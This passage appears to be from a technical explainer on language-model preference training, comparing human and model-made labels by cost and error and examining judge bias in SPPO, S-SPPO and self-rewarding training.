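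The ARMOR result is consistent with *RSPO*'s diversity scores, because a penalty can preserve more variety than no penalty and still lose much of the reference's variety. The settings also differ. ARMOR's rewards come from checking final answers, so there are no judge errors, and its reference is the best checkpoint so far. When Huang, Wu and colleagues penalised distance from the original base model instead, performance deteriorated rapidly. In *RSPO*, the base model was already a capable chat model and the judge was small, so staying close to the base model was more useful.

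## What cheaper preference data costs in judge errors

Labels from a judge model cost roughly a hundredth as much as labels from people. But a policy trained on them also learns the judge's mistakes, which tend to repeat across pairs instead of cancelling out.

### What each method needs

The table leaves out the data behind the base model. In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and judges them.

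| Method | Human comparisons | Human-written answers | Prompts | Judge | Fresh answers | Models in memory during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF with PPO | Yes, for the reward model | No | Yes | The reward model | Throughout | Policy, reference, reward model and usually a value model |
| DPO | Yes | No | Those in the pairs | None | None | Policy, plus the reference unless its log-probabilities are stored |
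| SPIN | None | One per prompt | Those in the SFT dataset | None | Every round | Same as DPO |
| Judged self-play in rounds, such as SPPO | No new ones | No | Yes | A separate model | Every round | Same as DPO (the judge runs beforehand) |
| Self-rewarding | No new ones | No | Yes | The policy itself | Every round | Same as DPO |

Methods that need no new preference comparisons still rely on earlier data or training. PairRM, the small judge in the SPPO experiments, was trained on existing comparisons. SPIN needs no comparisons, but a person or a stronger model had to write every winning answer. For UltraChat, one of OpenAI's models wrote them. A self-rewarding model depends on whatever ability to judge it picked up in earlier training.

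These costs can still be worth sharing across training runs. One judge can label data for many of them, and an existing SFT dataset costs nothing to reuse. SPIN overtook DPO on one leaderboard without new labels, and SPACE did better with 50,000 dataset answers than SFT with 200,000.

### The price of 60,000 comparisons

As of 2026, Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and that of a model comparison at less than one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) estimates $1.30 for a human comparison. The paper's model-made pairs cost $0.0102 each for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, including writing the prompt and both answers.

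| Source of labels | Price per comparison | Price of 60,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, Lambert | $1 to over $10 | $60,000 to over $600,000 |
| People, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $78,000 |
| Model, Lambert | Under $0.01 | Under $600 |
| Model, Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $0.0102 | $612 |
| Model, Banerjee and colleagues, summarisation | $0.0194 | $1,164 |

The $1.30 is a rough figure from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers wrote conversations to try to provoke harmful replies, as well as comparing answers. It covers only their pay, which the project reported as "at least" $60,000.

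Simple labels cost far less than comparisons of long answers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of 8.3 cents per TikTok comment labelled for hate speech by workers paid £9 an hour, which works out at about 25 seconds per comment. If comparing two long answers takes five minutes, 60,000 comparisons would take 5,000 hours and cost about $60,000 at the same wage.

Judged self-play also needs several comparisons per prompt. With five answers per prompt, there are ten pairs to compare, so 60,000 prompts require 600,000 comparisons, which would cost $6,000 at one cent each. A small judge keeps this affordable. In one replication of the SPPO set-up, generating and labelling the answers took about 49 minutes per round on eight H100 processors, or roughly 20 processor-hours for all three rounds.

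### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two kinds of data at equal cost. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO at β = 0.1. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic answers, and a 32-billion-parameter judge voted 32 times on each pair. A different model then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

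Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Synthetic data matched or beat all the human datasets at every budget up to $1,000, which is unsurprising because $1,000 bought only 769 human comparisons but about 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, human data never matched the best synthetic results. Llama's win rate peaked at 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

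More synthetic data eventually stopped helping. At the $1,000 level, Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the single generator and judge, rather than the budget, limits performance.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of label quality, because the synthetic budget also paid for answers from a recent instruction-tuned model, and SFT trained directly on those answers. The final evaluator was also a model, although its judgments matched those of two human annotators about as often as the annotators' judgments matched each other. That check covered only 50 comparisons per task, and both annotators were co-authors of the study.

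On summarisation, Llama did worse with every split of the budget between human and synthetic data than at its peak with either source alone. Targeting the human labels seems to work better. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with a model's labels, has people relabel 6–7% of the data, and uses a reward model to extend the corrections to the rest. Policies trained on the resulting data had higher win rates than those trained entirely on human labels. At the prices above, labelling 60,000 comparisons this way, with 7% relabelled by people, would cost about $6,100 in total.

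### Repeated errors

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preferences have low noise and high bias. A larger dataset helps to average out unrelated mistakes by annotators, but if a judge always favours longer answers, more data only reinforces that bias in the policy.

Repeated voting also can't correct errors that a judge makes consistently. The judge that labelled the synthetic helpfulness data agreed with its own majority verdict 91.9% of the time on average, but this only shows that its labels are stable.

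In an older benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested reward models on a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data they had cleaned with GPT-4. Beaver-7B picked the right answer in 61.8% of harmlessness comparisons but only 25.4% of one set of helpfulness comparisons. Random guessing would score 50%, so on helpfulness the model systematically gave higher scores to the answers labelled worse, and a policy trained to maximise those scores would learn to produce such answers.

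Human labels can be biased too. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes, lowered all three models' helpfulness scores. Votes reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. DPO is sensitive to data quality, so such a source is risky.

### Confident winners between similar answers

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined how PairRM handles answers with nearly the same meaning, using a separate text-embedding model to measure similarity. Two such answers should each win about half the time, but PairRM often gave one of them a win probability close to 0 or 1.

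Because SPPO turns win rates into targets, the policy then makes a large update to fit what may be an arbitrary choice.

S-SPPO makes two corrections. The main one moves the win rate P towards one half as the similarity S approaches 1:

P_c = ½ + (1 − S)(P − ½).

If P and S are both 0.9, the corrected win rate is 0.54 and, at SPPO's usual η, the target falls from 400 nats to 40. The other correction penalises similarity between the policy's own internal representations of the two answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues worry that without this penalty, weaker targets would let the model stop distinguishing between different answers.

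They otherwise followed SPPO's procedure. The table gives third-round results.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 28.53% | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 30.84% | 23.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 38.77% | 29.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 40.95% | 31.5% | 78.9% |

The gains are consistent but small. On AlpacaEval 2 they are just over two points, little more than the difference between two runs of SPPO's first round. SPPO's Arena-Hard score with Llama fell from 31.0% to 29.8% over the rounds. A 1.2-point drop on that benchmark could easily be noise, though Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe it as a "severe performance collapse".

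With a newer version of the AlpacaEval judge, Llama scored 44.79% with SPPO, 46.16% with corrected win rates alone, 45.20% with the representation penalty alone and 47.46% with both. Correcting the win rates seems to matter more than adding the penalty, though these differences are also small.

The explanation for the gain is uncertain. Two answers to the same prompt usually have a lot in common, so multiplying by 1 − S probably shrinks most of SPPO's targets, not just those for near-duplicates. A smaller η would also shrink the targets, so some of the gain may come from moving the policy less. A run that multiplied every target by the average value of 1 − S would test this.

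After the correction, the win rates of two answers against each other still add up to one, so SPPO's convergence result for the average policy also holds for the corrected game. The bound for the representation penalty is much less useful. It guarantees only that an opponent wins at most ½ + 2λ of the time, where λ is the penalty's weight. The experiments used λ = 1, which gives a bound of 2.5, and a win rate cannot exceed 1.

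S-SPPO can weaken a verdict but not reverse it. This is sensible because an embedding model may miss a single "not" that changes the meaning of a proof. But the method therefore cannot correct PairRM when two answers differ and the judge picks the worse one. The S-SPPO Llama model's answers were about 7% longer than the SPPO model's, so the method doesn't appear to have removed the judge's bias towards length.

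### When the model judges itself

Self-rewarding training removes the separate judge. In a typical round, the model writes several answers to each question, judges them, and trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. The updated model then writes and judges the next round's answers. A bad update can therefore make the model worse at both answering questions and spotting bad answers.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested this loop on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran three rounds with five answers per question and β = 0.1, and treated GPT-5's judgements as correct. The main task was safety, and they measured answer quality as the share of answers that GPT-5 classified as safe.

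The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, failed even with ordinary prompts, its share of safe answers falling from 88.6% to 45.4%. The three larger models were stable until Zhu and colleagues changed the training prompts. One stress test favoured questions on which the model judged poorly, and another reworded the questions. The smallest model's share of safe answers fell to 39.9% and 32.1% in these tests. CREAM, a variant that uses the agreement between successive rounds' rankings to weight the pairs, usually held up better but also deteriorated.

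Zhu and colleagues tested how accurate the judge's verdicts must be by flipping some of them while training Llama-3.1-8B. Before this training, 89.9% of the model's answers were safe.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in safe answers after three rounds |
| --- | --- |
| 84.8% (no verdicts flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| About 76% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

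A judge that was right three-quarters of the time made the model worse. The 80% threshold isn't a general rule, because the threshold was different for Llama-3.2-3B. High agreement with GPT-5 doesn't guarantee improvement either. In one stress test on general-knowledge questions, Qwen-3-4B finished with slightly worse answers than it started with, although its verdicts still matched GPT-5's 87.7% of the time.

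To separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by the self-rewarding loop, Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs with a frozen copy of the initial model as the judge. Both versions shared the same first update. With 72.1% initial agreement, the self-rewarding model lost another 12.8 points after that update, while the model with the frozen judge lost 0.1. Almost all of that further loss came from the judge changing along with the policy.

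Their remedy limits how much each update changes the model's verdicts. They keep 16 question-answer pairs as probes and calculate which changes to the model's parameters would most directly alter its verdict on each one. During training, they remove half of the part of each update that lies in those directions. If Δ is the proposed update and Q is a matrix whose columns span the directions, the model receives

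Δ − ½QQᵀΔ.

To a first approximation, this halves the update's effect on the 16 verdicts and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. It needs no outside labels and added about 2.4% to the running time.

The next table compares the remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. The stress test is the one that favours poorly judged questions.

| Training | Safe answers, ordinary prompts | Safe answers, stress test |
| --- | --- | --- |
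| Before training | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Self-rewarding | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| With the projection | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| With a frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

The projection prevented most of the damage and barely reduced performance when training was already stable. Removing the same number of random directions, with updates of matched size, left the model at 79.9% under the stress test, so the choice of directions mattered. With ordinary prompts, the projection also raised Llama-3.2-3B's final score from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its score before training.

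Freezing the judge is simpler than the projection. Under stress, it did slightly better on this model and slightly worse on Qwen-2.5-7B (79.4% against 81.7%). The main argument for letting the judge change is that it can improve. On Llama with ordinary prompts, its agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, but safe answers increased by only 0.7 points more than with a frozen judge. All these comparisons come from single runs.

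A developer can check a judge without relabelling the whole dataset. Estimates from 256 outside labels came within 0.1 points of the full measurement on average, and 32 were enough to distinguish the healthy run from the damaged one. At $1.30 each, 256 human labels would cost about $330 per round.

### Prompts that are too hard

Prompts are the cheapest data in judged self-play, but using all of them may not be best. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) ranked about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts by difficulty. The policy wrote ten answers to each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them, and a lower average score meant a harder prompt. They then trained with DPO on the best and worst of five answers per prompt.

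Training Tulu-3-8B, an instruction-tuned Llama model, on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with an average of 29.5% for equal-sized random samples of the other prompts. Training on only the easiest 30% gave better results than using the full set.

| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
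| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 34.37% | 38.8% | 29.24% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.48% | 34.1% | 27.88% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.89% | 40.1% | 31.43% | 23.1% |

The random sample shows that training on less data does not help by itself. But Xiao and colleagues chose 30% because it gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score of the percentages they tried on Tulu, so the 4.5-point gain there is probably inflated. The Arena-Hard gains of 1.3 and 1.9 points are a fairer guide, and they are close to the noise level.

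One possible reason is that all five answers to a hard prompt are poor, so the policy learns to imitate the least bad one. Xiao and colleagues tested this by improving the chosen answers. Neither picking the best of 20 samples nor taking the chosen answers from a 70-billion-parameter model helped. In one version, the larger model's answers lowered the win rate to 26.1%, perhaps because they were too unlike the policy's own. Training on easy prompts first and hard ones later didn't help either.

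Judge errors could also contribute, since the difficulty score comes from the same reward model that picks the winners. A low score may mean that the answers are bad, or that the reward model misjudges answers to that prompt. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings matched the ranking in more than 85% of cases, which suggests that the answers are bad. The study did not measure how often the reward model picked the wrong winner on hard prompts.

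The effect also depends on the policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, scored 34.3% after training on the hardest quarter of prompts and 34.8% after training on equally large samples of easier ones. Developers would therefore need to repeat the ranking for each new model, and pruning may not help if the model is already capable.

### Which errors a KL penalty can limit

A penalty for moving away from the base model works best against judge errors on answers that the base model rarely gives, such as the overrated answer in the earlier three-answer example.

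The result is different if the judge is wrong about common answers. Suppose the base model gives a good answer half the time and a padded one the other half, and the judge scores the padded one a point higher. The optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the padded answer 55% of the time at β = 5 and 73% at β = 1. Every finite β makes the policy worse than the base model, so only a better judge would make training worthwhile. PairRM's bias towards length is partly this kind of error, since capable models often write long answers. RSPO's test with a stronger judge was too ambiguous to show how much a better judge would reduce the need for a penalty.

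The harm from arbitrary verdicts between near-identical answers is easier to limit. These verdicts don't consistently favour one kind of answer, so the main danger is that the policy changes a lot to fit them. A stronger penalty, a smaller η and S-SPPO's correction all reduce that change.

In self-rewarding training, DPO's loss measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the reference, but it does not directly constrain the policy's verdicts as a judge. Those verdicts respond to a different kind of prompt, so they can change a great deal while the answers change little. Some of Zhu and colleagues' runs collapsed at β = 0.1, the only value they tested. A larger β might have slowed the collapse, but a frozen or external judge addresses the cause more directly.

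Hard prompts call for better prompt selection or a stronger policy. Raising β would weaken the updates from hard prompts, but also the useful updates from easy ones.
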